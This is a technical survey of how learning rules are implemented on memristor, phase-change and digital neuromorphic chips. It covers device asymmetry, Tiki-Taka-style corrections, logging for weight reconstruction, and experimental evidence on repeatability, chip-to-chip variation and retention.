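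The chip works because its designers use drift only where they can predict it. *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (光明日报, 2026) describes the change in conductance as predictable and controllable within a certain time window. The chip can also rewrite a cell before each search, so errors need not build up from one search to the next. A stored weight has neither advantage because it must stay close to its value for months after a single write, through temperature changes and billions of reads. The same chip stores its neural network's weights this way, in phase-change cells, and drift in those cells is still an error.

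## How learning rules are carried out in hardware

A learning rule determines which devices on a chip receive pulses, how many they receive and in which direction. It uses signals such as the activity of the units, the error at the output or the timing of spikes. The physics described above determines how far each pulse moves the conductance. Learning rules differ in the signals they use, and therefore in what an engineer would have to record to reconstruct how a chip arrived at its weights.

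### One weight update, from input to conductance

Renaudineau and colleagues trained a small array to tell four species of bear apart. An image network in software reduced each photograph to 32 features, each with a value of −1, 0 or +1. The team applied these values to the array as −0.2, 0 or +0.2 volts. The output currents gave a score for each species, and software turned the scores into probabilities.

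Suppose that a photograph shows a polar bear and the network gives "brown bear" a probability of 0.7. Software calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error grows as a weight grows. For the weight between feature j and output i, it is

gradient = (p_i − t_i) · x_j,

where p_i is the probability, t_i is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the others, and x_j is the feature. For a feature of +1 and the brown-bear output, the gradient is 0.7, so this weight should fall. The team combined the gradients of 16 photographs and ignored any result below a threshold. If the result was positive, the positive device of the differential pair received one weak reset pulse, which lowered the weight. If it was negative, the other device received the pulse and the weight rose. The controller then read both devices again and logged the result.

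That last reading matters for anyone who wants to know the weights later, because the alternative, replaying every pulse in a model from a known state, is inexact when real devices respond randomly. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, put the random variation between pulses at roughly 5% to 100% of a typical step. At 100%, if the variations are independent, 1,000 pulses leave an error of about 32 steps. Differences between devices can cause larger errors. If a device's typical step is 20% larger than the replay assumes, 1,000 pulses in one direction leave an error of 200 steps. A replay therefore needs a response curve for every device, and measuring that curve takes pulses that change the device.

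Regular readings of the conductances are the most dependable record of analogue weights. An engineer would also want a log of the signals that caused the updates, because the readings don't show why the weights changed.

### Rules based on spike timing

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a rule for spiking networks that neuroscientists first observed in living synapses. A connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, and weaker if it fires shortly after. With Δt as the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending neuron's, the usual formula is

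Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0,

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible weight change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the change shrinks as the time between the spikes grows. If both A values are 0.01 and both time constants are 20 milliseconds, a sending spike 10 milliseconds before the receiving spike raises the weight by 0.0061. The opposite order lowers it by the same amount.

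A memristor can carry out this rule without a circuit that calculates exponentials. Each neuron sends a long, shaped voltage pulse to its side of the device when it fires. One pulse is too weak to change the conductance much, but two overlapping pulses can exceed the switching voltage, and the size of the overlap depends on Δt. However, every neuron needs a circuit to shape these pulses.

Garg (2024), in *Neuromorphic in-memory learning with analog integrated circuits and nanoscale memristive devices*, removed the need for such circuits with voltage-dependent synaptic plasticity, a rule that uses a neuron's membrane potential. This potential is a running total that resets when the neuron fires, so it shows whether the neuron fired recently and the chip doesn't have to store spike times. In simulations with models of oxide and ferroelectric devices, networks using the rule recognised up to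 90% of handwritten digits.

STDP only strengthens or weakens connections according to which neurons fire together, whether or not the result is useful. Three-factor rules add a signal that carries this information, such as a reward or an error. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent spike pairs, and the weight changes only when the third signal M arrives:

de/dt = −e/τ_e + (changes proposed by STDP) and dw/dt = M(t) · e(t).

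If the pair of spikes above raises the trace by 0.0061 and the trace fades with a time constant of one second, a brief reward of strength 1 arriving half a second later raises the weight by 0.0037. Without a reward, the weight stays the same.

A related rule called e-prop trains recurrent spiking networks, in which neurons feed back into each other. Its update is Δw = −η · Σ L(t) · e(t), where η is the learning rate, L(t) is a learning signal calculated from the error at the output, and e(t) is the eligibility trace. Demirağ (2024), in *Analog Alchemy*, simulated e-prop on a statistical model of phase-change devices and found that the hardware had to accumulate gradients before applying them. Most single updates are smaller than the smallest reliable change in conductance, so applying each one immediately would mostly add noise. Demirağ also built eligibility traces from phase-change cells,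 using the cells' drift to make the traces fade.

To explain weights learned in these ways, an engineer would need a log of both neurons' spike times, the third signal over time and the pulses applied. With a 20-millisecond time constant, an error of 1 millisecond in Δt changes an update by about 5%. If the trace is an analogue quantity, as in Demirağ's cells, spike times alone don't determine it, so the log must also include readings of the trace. For Garg's rule, it must include the membrane potential at each update.

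### Gradient descent by pulses

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with several layers, backpropagation calculates the gradients by sending the error backwards through the weights. A crossbar can do this physically: the circuit applies the error signals to the columns as voltages and reads the currents on the rows, the reverse of normal use. Each weight then has to change by

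Δw_ij = −η · x_i · δ_j,

where x_i is the input on its row and δ_j is the error signal on its column.

A crossbar can make all these changes at once. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each row sends random pulses with a probability proportional to x_i, and each column with a probability proportional to δ_j. A device changes by one step when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide, so its average change is proportional to the product of x_i and δ_j. If the row pulses with probability 0.5 and the column with probability 0.4 in each of ten time slots, the average number of coincidences is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. The actual number is 2 in only 30% of cases, and in 11% the device does not change at all. Li and colleagues proved that these errors average to zero, with a variance proportional to the learning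 rate times the size of a step.

Updating the whole array takes the same time whatever its size. According to *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit* (2023), this speed requires devices that withstand very many pulses and whose conductance changes in small steps, nearly equal in both directions and nearly independent of the present conductance. Mixed-precision training instead accumulates gradients in digital memory and sends pulses to a device only when the total for that device is large enough. It works with worse devices, but needs a stored number and digital arithmetic for every weight.

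A mixed-precision chip can log the exact pulse commands from its digital memory, but a log of random-coincidence updates must include every x and δ, plus the random streams or the seed that generated them. Keeping the training data is not enough, because δ depends on outputs that the chip calculated with its imperfect weights. A replay with slightly different weights would produce different errors and therefore different pulses.

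### Why unequal steps bias learning

In most memristors, upward and downward pulses applied at the same conductance change it by different amounts. In a simple model, a weight w between −1 and 1 rises by α(1 − w) with each upward pulse and falls by α(1 + w) with each downward pulse. Steps toward either end of the range shrink as the weight approaches that end, much as the conductance of the phase-change cells described earlier levelled off.

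If w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, an upward pulse raises the weight by 0.005 to 0.505, and a downward pulse then lowers it by 0.01505 to 0.48995. The commands cancel, but the weight has fallen by about 0.01. If the downward pulse comes first, the weight ends at 0.49015, so a log that only counts the pulses in each direction isn't quite enough to calculate the final weight. After 34 up-down pairs the weight has halved, and after 100 pairs it is about 0.06.

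The weight stops moving near zero because the two steps are equal there. Researchers call this value the symmetric point. Wu and colleagues write the steps as α·q₊(w) and α·q₋(w), and separate their average F = (q₋ + q₊)/2 from half their difference G = (q₋ − q₊)/2. A requested change Δ then has the effect

w_new = w + Δ · F(w) − |Δ| · G(w).

In the example, F is 1 and G is w. The last term contains the absolute value of Δ, so it pulls the weight towards the symmetric point whether the learning rule's update is positive or negative.

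This pull would matter little if requests stopped once the weight was right, but they don't. The chip estimates gradients from a few examples at a time, so individual gradients remain noisy even when their average is zero. Suppose the best weight is 0.5, the error is ½(w − 0.5)², and noise adds or subtracts s from each gradient with equal probability. The requests balance the pull, on average, at

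w = 0.5/(1 + s).

With s = 0.25 the weight settles around 0.4, and with s = 1 around 0.25. The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it scales the requests and the pull equally. In an ordinary processor, lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of gradient noise.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a single weight with constant noise, this kind of training minimises the intended error plus a hidden penalty for distance from the symmetric point. Li and colleagues added a lower bound showing that, for some problems, gradient descent on one array leaves an error that further training cannot remove. The bias is systematic, so an engineer who knew each device's response curve and the gradient noise could estimate it in advance.

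### Tiki-Taka and its successors

*Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019), by Tayfun Gokmen and Wilfried Haensch, introduced the Tiki-Taka method, which counters this bias with an auxiliary array, P. The main array holds the weights W, while P receives the noisy gradient pulses. The circuit regularly reads P and moves W in the direction given by the values stored there. Wu and colleagues analyse a form in which the network computes with W + γP, where γ is a fixed factor.

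If W is too low, the gradients keep pushing P upwards, and the transfers raise W. Once W is right, the best value of P is zero. If zero is also P's symmetric point, the pull towards it no longer competes with learning. In the 2019 simulations, networks trained this way on very asymmetric devices were indistinguishable from networks trained on ideal ones. The method does not help when a weight reaches the end of its conductance range.

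*Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) gave a convergence proof for Tiki-Taka, which until then had been a heuristic that worked in practice. Wu and colleagues extended the theory to more general response curves and found that Tiki-Taka can perform poorly when the symmetric point, where upward and downward steps are equal, is not zero. If the steps for a weight w are α(1 + c)(1 − w) upwards and α(1 − c)(1 + w) downwards, the symmetric point is at w = c. In their simulation, raising c from 0.1 to 0.3 made Tiki-Taka perform worse than plain gradient descent.

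The standard remedy is to calibrate each device before training. A controller sends alternating pulses until the device settles at its symmetric point, as the weight in the example above settled near zero. The controller then writes this value into a reference device, and the circuit subtracts the reference from every later reading. In *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that, with a step of 0.001, reducing the error in the average symmetric point of a simulated array to 1% required more than 2,000 pulses per device. The number of pulses is inversely proportional to the step size, so devices with finer steps, which are otherwise better for learning, take longer to calibrate.

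Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate the symmetric point during training. Their method, RIDER, keeps a moving average Q of the auxiliary array in digital memory,

Q_new = (1 − ρ) · Q + ρ · P,

where ρ is a small constant, and uses P − Q wherever Tiki-Taka uses P. An enhanced version, E-RIDER, reverses the sign of the gradient pulses at random times and corrects for the reversal when it updates the main array. In P, the gradient signal then keeps changing sign while the pull of the device does not, so averaging removes most of the signal and leaves the symmetric point. The team compared methods on a small digit-recognition network whose devices had only four or five distinct levels. With symmetric points that averaged 0.4 and had a standard deviation of 1.0, E-RIDER reached 88.0%, an earlier tracking method called AGAD 86.5%, and an improved version of Tiki-Taka 67.1%.

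A device that changes in coarse steps cannot store a weight precisely. Li and colleagues address this by combining several arrays, like the digits of a number. Suppose a device can store only multiples of 0.1 and the best weight is 0.637. The main array stores 0.6. A second array, which counts a tenth as much, stores 0.4 and brings the total to 0.64. A third, which counts a hundredth as much, stores −0.3 and brings the total to 0.637. The arrays learn at different speeds, so that each finer array can correct the error left by the coarser ones before they change again.

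In simulations with four levels per device, the improved Tiki-Taka algorithm reached 11.3% accuracy on a task with 100 image categories. Li and colleagues' method reached 69.6% with eight arrays, close to the 70.3% of mixed-precision training. More arrays did not always improve accuracy, which fell from 92.0% with six arrays to 90.7% with eight on a task with ten categories.

These comparisons come from IBM's simulation toolkit, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method on real hardware. To trace a weight learned this way, an engineer would need readings of every array, the digital average Q, the times of the sign reversals and a list of transfers. Reading only the main array can be misleading, because the network may compute with the sum of all the arrays.

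### What the convergence proofs assume

Convergence proofs show that the average error falls towards some limit as training continues. These proofs assume that the devices' response curves stay fixed throughout training. Wu and colleagues also assume that the curves are smooth, that an upward pulse raises the weight on average and a downward pulse lowers it, and that the weights stay away from the ends of their range. Their exact result for Tiki-Taka also requires the symmetric point to be at zero. Li and colleagues make similar assumptions.

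Real devices break some of these conditions. The "wake-up" that Renaudineau and colleagues measured changes the response curves with use, and a few of their devices tended to move in the wrong direction. Phase-change cells lack gradual downward steps. Training can still work when the violations are small, but the theorems no longer guarantee the result.

RIDER's proof drops the requirement that the symmetric point be at zero, but adds others. It assumes that every pulse has a minimum effect, whereas the devices in Xiao and colleagues' simulations stop responding at the ends of their range. It also requires noisy gradients, because P moves towards its symmetric point only when it receives pulses. Xiao and colleagues call this condition mild, but their theorem requires the average size of each gradient to be at least about 5.7σ/μ, where σ is the noise limit and μ measures how sharply the error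 curves around its minimum. (The factor is larger if the device's response varies over its range.) Near the best weights, the average size cannot be much above σ, so the condition can hold there only if μ is at least about 5.7, which limits the proof to sharply curved problems.

The main proofs for Tiki-Taka, the multi-array method and RIDER all assume an error function with a single lowest point, but deep networks have many different sets of weights that work about equally well. Wu and colleagues believe their theory can do without this assumption, but leave that to future work. The assumption matters for predicting a particular chip because it means that any two chips that converge must end up with similar weights. Without it, both could learn the task and still give different answers to the same input.

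### Forward-only learning

Backpropagation needs memory for the activity of every layer and circuits that run the crossbar in reverse. Forward-only rules avoid both by giving each layer its own objective. Renaudineau and colleagues used a version of Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. The network receives each example once with its correct label and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the correct combination and weakly to the wrong one.

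The strength of a layer's response is its "goodness", g = Σh², where h is the activity of each unit. With a plus sign for the correct label and a minus sign for the wrong one, the layer minimises

L = −½ [log S(g⁺ − θ⁺) + log(1 − S(g⁻ − θ⁻))],

where θ⁺ and θ⁻ are thresholds and S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For an active unit, the gradient for one weight is

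−(1 − S⁺) · x⁺ · h⁺ + S⁻ · x⁻ · h⁻.

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the two values of the logistic function, x is the input to the weight, and h is the activity of the unit that the weight feeds. All of these values are available within the layer.

For example, suppose the input is 1 in both passes. With the correct label, the unit's activity is 0.5 and goodness is 1 below its threshold, so S⁺ is 0.27. With the wrong label, activity is 0.8 and goodness is 1 above its threshold, so S⁻ is 0.73. The gradient is −0.73 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.8 = +0.22. If this exceeds the update threshold, the positive device of the pair receives one reset pulse.

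The team also tested a competitive rule that needs only one pass per example. It divides a layer's units into clusters, one per class, and the output layer learns to raise the goodness of the correct cluster and lower that of the others. In the first layer, the team reversed the objective, so that the correct cluster became less active. This gave no benefit in software, but on the hardware it reduced the number of pulses and made learning more stable. The team trained one layer at a time because random changes in one layer disturbed learning in the other.

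Every update is a reset pulse on one of the two devices, so a weight moves up and down by the same physical process. This avoids the mismatch between set and reset, although the two devices still differ from each other. However, every update also lowers a conductance. After many updates that cancel out, a pair at 90 and 80 µS might reach 40 and 30 µS, with the same weight but less room for further learning. Renaudineau and colleagues suggest reading the difference, restoring both devices to a high conductance and then lowering one to recreate the weight.

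A reconstruction would require the order of the examples, the randomly chosen wrong labels, the layers' training schedule, the update thresholds, the pulses and any such restorations. In these experiments, the controller read the array after every update, so recording the weights took almost no extra work. A commercial chip might skip most of these readings to save energy, and its owner would then know the weights only at the times when the chip read them.

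### Learning from the difference between two equilibria

A network of resistors with fixed input voltages settles into a stable state, or equilibrium, in which the resistors dissipate the least power that the inputs allow. Two related methods, equilibrium propagation (Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio, 2017) and coupled learning (Menachem Stern and colleagues, 2021), use this behaviour to calculate weight changes without a separate backward pass.

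Both compare a free state, in which only the inputs are fixed, with a nudged state, in which the outputs move slightly towards their targets. If E is the energy that the network minimises and β is the strength of the nudge, equilibrium propagation changes each weight by

Δw = −(η/β) · (∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state).

As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary gradient descent. Equilibrium propagation nudges an output with a small force proportional to its error, while coupled learning holds the output at a value slightly closer to the target. In a resistor network, both lead to a rule of the form

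ΔG = k · (V_free² − V_nudged²),

where V is the voltage across one device and k sets the size of the change. Each device needs only its own two voltages.

In an example circuit, two 100 µS devices are in series between 1 volt and ground. The output, measured between them, is 0.5 volts, and the target is 0.6 volts. The nudge holds the output at 0.51 volts, which lowers the voltage across the upper device from 0.50 to 0.49 volts and raises the voltage across the lower one from 0.50 to 0.51 volts. With k at 1,000 µS per square volt, the upper conductance rises by 9.9 µS and the lower one falls by 10.1 µS. The new output is 0.55 volts, halfway to the target.

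The rule is sensitive to measurement error because it depends on small differences. If the circuit measures the nudged voltage across the upper device as 0.491 instead of 0.490 volts, its update is 10% too small. A stronger nudge makes the difference easier to measure but moves the rule further from true gradient descent. The hardware must also store the free state while it measures the nudged one, or use two copies of the network, and any mismatch between the copies adds a constant bias. Renaudineau and colleagues point to another drawback of earlier memristor experiments with rules of this kind, in which the network must settle repeatedly for every input.

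To reconstruct how a network learned, a log must include the inputs, the targets, the strength of each nudge, both settled voltages across every device and the resulting pulses. Some networks have several equilibria for the same input, so their logs must also include the starting voltages. A log of only the inputs and targets would omit the measurement errors that helped shape the weights.

### Digital learning engines

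Intel's Loihi chips store weights as whole numbers and change them by arithmetic. Each learning rule is a sum of terms, and each term multiplies a constant by quantities such as a trace of recent input spikes, a trace of recent output spikes or a reward. This format covers STDP and many three-factor rules.

Suppose a weight is 37, the input trace is 20, and the rule adds an eighth of the trace whenever the output neuron fires. The change is 2.5, which the chip must round. If it always rounds down, the new weight is 39. If it rounds up or down at random, the result depends on a pseudo-random number, which another computer can regenerate from the same seed. Adding 2 and then subtracting 2 returns the weight to exactly 37, unlike the pair of pulses in the analogue example. The weight may not return to its starting value if it hits a limit. With a maximum of 127, adding 2 to 126 gives 127, and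 subtracting 2 then gives 125, although a replay would also reach 125.

An exact reconstruction requires the chip's starting state (including its weights and traces), the learning rule and its settings, the random seeds, any rewards, and the time step in which each input spike arrived. It doesn't require a record of the spikes inside the network, because the replay generates them again. Leaving them out saves a lot of storage in large systems. Hala Point, Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, has 1.15 billion neurons. If each fired once a second and each record took 8 bytes, a log of all spikes would grow by about 9 gigabytes per second. Saving the weights at regular intervals shortens the replay and provides values to check it against.

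Loihi 2 is still the current generation of Intel's Loihi chips in December 2026. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes the "self-learning capabilities" of the first Loihi, a research chip. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* lists no chip after Loihi 2, although some websites mention a "Loihi 3". Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, which may be neuromorphic.

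A chip with digital weights may still not repeat a run exactly. On BrainScaleS-2, analogue sensors measure how closely the spikes of two neurons coincide, a converter turns the measurements into numbers, and a small processor uses them to calculate new digital weights. Replaying the same input spikes would give different results because the neurons and sensors are noisy. If the chip also logged the converter's readings, another computer could repeat every weight update exactly, but it could not predict the next reading.

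## What experiments show about repeatability and stability

High accuracy after one training run shows that a chip can learn. An engineer who wants to rely on the chip also needs to know whether it reaches that accuracy when it learns the task again, whether another chip of the same design does too, and whether the accuracy lasts. Few experiments answer all three questions.

Two training runs may reach the same accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs, or they may give the same answers with different weights. For most uses the answers matter more than the weights, but researchers often publish only accuracies.

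### Training the same memristors again

Renaudineau and colleagues ran the most detailed repeat experiments, training networks to tell brown bears, sloth bears, polar bears and giant pandas apart. They trained on about 3,200 photographs, expanded to 4,000 by flipping, rotating and recolouring some of them, and tested on about 540 others.

The simplest network had a single layer of 128 weights, stored in 256 memristors on a chip that also did the multiplications. Over five training runs, its accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.7% and averaged 69.5%. The same network reached 93.3% in ordinary software.

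The five runs started from different weights. Before each run, the team applied a set operation to every memristor, and the small differences this left within each pair became the starting weights. Later pulses added more random effects. The team also did five control runs in which software did the multiplications while the memristors still stored and changed the weights. The average learning curve was about the same, so errors in the analogue multiplication do not explain the low accuracy.

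Networks with two layers did much better and varied less. The team trained them on a larger array, using up to 8,064 memristors, in hardware-in-the-loop experiments. All reads and writes took place on the physical devices, but software did the multiplications, so the results don't include any errors that analogue multiplication would add in a multilayer network.

| Learning rule | Test accuracy in five runs, sorted (%) | Average (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
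|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 87.87, 89.89, 90.44, 90.62, 91.18 | 90.0 | 1.1 |
| Forward-Forward | 87.68, 88.05, 89.89, 90.44, 91.36 | 89.5 | 1.4 |
| Competitive forward | 86.03, 89.52, 90.44, 90.62, 91.18 | 89.6 | 1.8 |

In software, backpropagation and Forward-Forward both reach about 93.8%. Renaudineau and colleagues attribute the smaller spread to redundancy, because a hidden layer distributes the evidence over many weights, so a few bad devices matter less. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of redundancy, because the single-layer chip also came from a newer manufacturing process and used shorter pulses at a lower voltage.

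The team found no statistically significant difference between the three rules. With five runs per rule and this much spread, the averages would have to differ by two or three points to reach significance, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of one point. The spread may matter more than the average to someone who owns a single chip. The worst competitive-forward run misclassified about 28 more test images than the best.

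The table does not show how often the runs gave the same answers. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every image or disagree on as many as a fifth of them.

The team also retrained one physical array several times, alternating between the four bears and four kinds of bird. Each task took 30 passes through the training images. Between tasks, a strong reset followed by a set returned every memristor to a high conductance. The array regained high accuracy on both tasks each time, with no steady decline. This is good evidence that the hardware is reusable. It does not show that the array can learn birds without forgetting bears, because every switch deliberately erased the previous network.

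The restoration step matters for repeatability. A training run used at most about 1,000 pulses per device, and the response to weak resets became markedly more irregular after 2,000 to 3,000 pulses. After a few training runs without restoring its devices, a chip could therefore leave the range in which these results hold.

### Circuits that repeat their errors

Randomness is only one reason a circuit may fail to settle on the right weights. Experiments with self-learning resistor networks show that a circuit can drift away from a correct solution even when it follows almost the same path every time.

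In *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (2021), Dillavou, Stern and colleagues built two identical copies of such a network in the laboratory. The copies receive different voltages at their terminals, and small circuits compare the two responses locally and adjust the resistors. This implements the comparison of free and nudged states described earlier, without a central processor to calculate the updates.

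Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, studied a later version in which each adjustable resistor is a transistor controlled by the voltage on a capacitor. It contains no memristors, but it has the same problem of small errors in analogue updates. They trained it on two tasks in alternation. Its settings kept moving in a cycle, whereas a perfect circuit would settle on values that solve both tasks. When the circuit switched tasks every 0.1 seconds, the errors stayed low and fairly steady. When it spent 1.5 seconds on each task, the error on the idle task grew, and it went on changing even after the error on the active task had levelled off.

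To find the cause, the team built a much smaller circuit with two adjustable resistors and one fixed resistor. It followed the same smooth path whatever its starting settings, even when it started at a solution to both tasks. Random noise would not produce such repeatable paths. Dillavou and colleagues explained them with a small, constant bias in the update of each resistor. Near a solution, their model is

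dg/dt = −M(g − g*) + b.

Here g is the list of control voltages, g* is a list that solves the task, M describes how strongly learning corrects errors in each direction, and b is the bias. In some directions the settings can change without affecting the task, so M is zero and learning does not counteract the bias.

In a hypothetical task, two settings must add up to 10, and both start at 5. The bias raises the first by 0.02 per second and lowers the second by 0.01. Learning keeps the sum close to 10 but does not correct the difference between the settings, which grows by 0.03 per second. After 100 seconds, the settings are at about 6.5 and 3.5. The error on this task is still close to zero, but the difference has changed by 3, which affects a second task that depends on it.

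Using a bias measured on the real circuit, the model predicted the errors and the distance travelled well, but the exact paths less well. The team also developed a modified training procedure, overclamping, which greatly reduced the effects of the bias without a digital model of the circuit. A second circuit would have its own biases, so it could be just as repeatable as the first and still drift to different settings.

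Measuring the error on one task may not reveal changes that affect other tasks. Some changes are even harder to detect because they don't alter any steady measurement at the accessible terminals. For example, two 100 µS resistors in series conduct 50 µS, and so do a 75 µS and a 150 µS resistor in series. Someone measuring only at the outer ends cannot tell the pairs apart.

In *Blind directions of physical learning networks*, Nguyen and Vu (2026) analysed this problem for larger networks. One example has 16 nodes and 32 resistors, with eight nodes accessible for measurement. Seven independent combinations of small changes in conductance have no first-order effect on any steady measurement at those eight nodes. They followed one such combination step by step on a computer and raised one conductance to 15.2 times its starting value without changing the measured response. For 74.6% of the possible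 choices of eight accessible nodes, only four such combinations exist, so careful placement of the contacts can reduce the problem. In recorded data from a physical self-learning circuit, they also found a split between visible and invisible changes.

Comparing the conductances of two trained circuits can exaggerate the difference between them, because very different conductances may produce identical outputs. Comparing their errors on one task can miss a difference that matters for another. Circuits with identical outputs may also diverge later, because the same learning pulse can affect them differently when their internal conductances differ.

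### Exact repeats on a digital chip

Digital learning avoids both random pulses and analogue bias, so a repeated run can give exactly the same result. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, tested a spiking network that learns to recognise objects from short video clips, seeing each frame only once. Its neurons store examples called prototypes. The neuron whose prototype is most similar to the input fires first, and its label becomes the prediction. If no prototype is similar enough or the prediction is wrong, the network stores the input as a new prototype.

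Hajizada and colleagues describe the entire course of learning as "bit-reproducible" when the random seed is fixed. The main random step occurs when several neurons fire at the same time and the host computer breaks the tie. With a fixed seed, it breaks the tie the same way in every run.

Their published accuracies still vary. After one clip for each of 40 kinds of object, accuracy was 55.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs. After 25 clips for each, it was 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But the team deliberately changed the order of the classes and the choice of clips between runs. A related algorithm on an ordinary processor had a standard deviation of 2.4 points after one clip for each kind of object, which suggests that almost all of the spread came from the data.

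A spread of one or two points can therefore mean quite different things on different hardware. On Loihi 2, an engineer who repeats the same data in the same order with the same seed can expect identical weights. In the memristor experiments, some of the spread would remain even with identical data, because identical pulses have different effects. Measuring that remaining spread would take several runs on one array with the same images in the same order.

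Another limitation of the Loihi 2 experiment is that the full learning rule, which keeps adjusting the prototypes, runs only in simulation. The network on the chip uses a simpler version that writes each prototype once and then freezes it, and this version needs about twice as many prototypes. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the simplification to current software limitations. A graphics processor outside the chip turns the video frames into features. For an exact replay, the owner should save those features, because recalculating them on other hardware could change their last digits.

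### Moving to another chip

There is less evidence about whether a second memristor chip would give the same result. Renaudineau and colleagues trained on two types of array without choosing good devices or masking bad ones, which is encouraging because the procedure was not tailored to one favorable set of devices. However, they do not compare several chips of the same type, so the spread they report between runs may understate the spread across many chips.

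One way to handle differences between chips is to train separate weights for each one. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory*, did this for a network that recalls a complete pattern from a damaged copy. They recorded which memristors in their array no longer responded to pulses, then trained the weights in software with those positions fixed at zero, so that the remaining weights could compensate. They then wrote the trained weights into the array. The network adapts to the chip before use and does not learn in operation, so during recall it belongs to the case of fixed weights in analogue devices.

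The chip stored ten images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The team flipped 10% of the pixels in each image and fed the network's output back into it. After five rounds, the images were not noticeably different from the originals. The conductances were much less exact, with a standard deviation of 3.9 µS from their targets on a scale from 0 to 150 µS. If the errors of two devices are independent, the difference between their conductances has a standard deviation of about 5.5 µS from its target.

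Recall can be accurate despite these errors because each round turns every output into +1 or −1, which removes any error that does not change the output's sign. In simulations of networks that store continuous values instead, errors of this size slightly reduced recall quality.

The method also tolerates many faults. In a 400-neuron network, far larger than the chip's 64-neuron network, it could store 115 patterns with half of the memristors stuck, compared with 35 for the best previous method. He and colleagues repeated their comparison of learning methods ten times with different randomly chosen images. The repeats show how much the result depends on the images but don't test how much it depends on the chip.

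Weights trained in this way suit only one array, because each array has stuck devices in different places and needs its own fault map and training. Two arrays could still recall the same ten images. A customer who needs a reliable memory could therefore specify which patterns every chip must recall, and how damaged the inputs may be, without requiring the same conductances.

Another approach is to load the same weights into every chip and let each chip correct its own errors by learning. STELLAR, the chip design mentioned in the opening section, demonstrated the necessary hardware early on. *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (Zhang et al., 2023) showed learning on the chip in motion control, image classification and speech recognition.

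A separate commentary by Zhang, Chu and Li (2024), *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning*, reports that the first layer's 78,400 weights came from software and that only the last layer's 1,000 weights were learned on the chip. The update circuit used the signs of the inputs, outputs and errors, and it did not check the conductances after each pulse. In one demonstration, software trained a small car's network to follow a light in dark scenes, and the chip then adjusted the last layer for bright ones.

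The commentary reports that learning on the chip raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 90.7% to 95.6%. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* gives the rise from 8.4% to 92.3% described earlier, so the figures probably come from runs with different starting weights. They show that adjusting a small part of a network can greatly improve it. They don't include the spread between runs or between chips, so they do not establish how closely two STELLAR chips would agree after learning.

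*Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) simulates larger self-learning transistor circuits that recognise digits. Circuits whose transistors were connected differently, and so responded differently to voltage, all reached between 96.7% and 98.1% accuracy. Circuits with quite different components can therefore learn the same task about equally well if each is trained with the components it has.

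The same work also simulated a harder test, in which a trained network is copied to mismatched hardware without retraining. It changed the network's transistors at random and averaged the accuracy over five sets of changes at each level of mismatch. The reference level was a standard deviation of 10 millivolts in the transistors' switching voltage and 0.5% in their strength. An average over five simulated chips is useful for choosing a design, but a manufacturer who must guarantee every chip also needs to know the worst cases, and five samples reveal little about those.

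### Months in storage and hours of reading

Two chips that learn equally well may both change afterwards. In a 90-day retention test by Renaudineau and colleagues, the conductance of 90.7% of the memristors shifted by less than 3 µS. The devices stayed at 23 °C and had no voltage across them between measurements. Each weight uses two devices, so if larger shifts occur independently, about 18% of weights would contain at least one device that had shifted by 3 µS or more.

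The trained networks tolerated such changes fairly well. A two-layer network trained by backpropagation showed no significant loss of accuracy after a week, but was about three points less accurate after one month and after three months. A network trained by the competitive-forward rule showed no drop over two months. According to the abstract, trained models keep their accuracy for at least one month, which fits the result for the competitive-forward network but not the one for backpropagation.

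Each of these curves comes from a single circuit, and the competitive-forward network started at 88%, below the average for its rule. Renaudineau and colleagues attribute its greater stability to its larger output layer, in which a group of 12 neurons represents each species. They may be right, but with only one network of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

The team also looked at which images the backpropagation network began to misclassify after 8 and 20 days. Most lay near the edges of the four species' groups in a map of the image features, so they were probably difficult from the start. This helps predict failures, because small changes in the weights should first affect inputs on which the network was nearly undecided. A loss of three percentage points of accuracy corresponds to about 16 of the 540 test images, but more answers may have changed, since some images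 can go from wrong to right.

Chips in storage are an easier test of stability than chips in use. To test the effect of reading, the team took a trained competitive-forward network and read every memristor once every two seconds for 25 hours, or about 45,000 times. Accuracy stayed within roughly half a percentage point of its starting value. The team then wrote the same weights with a conventional program-and-verify method, which used set pulses and six conductance levels. With this method, accuracy started at 90.07% and fell by nearly three percentage points over the same period.

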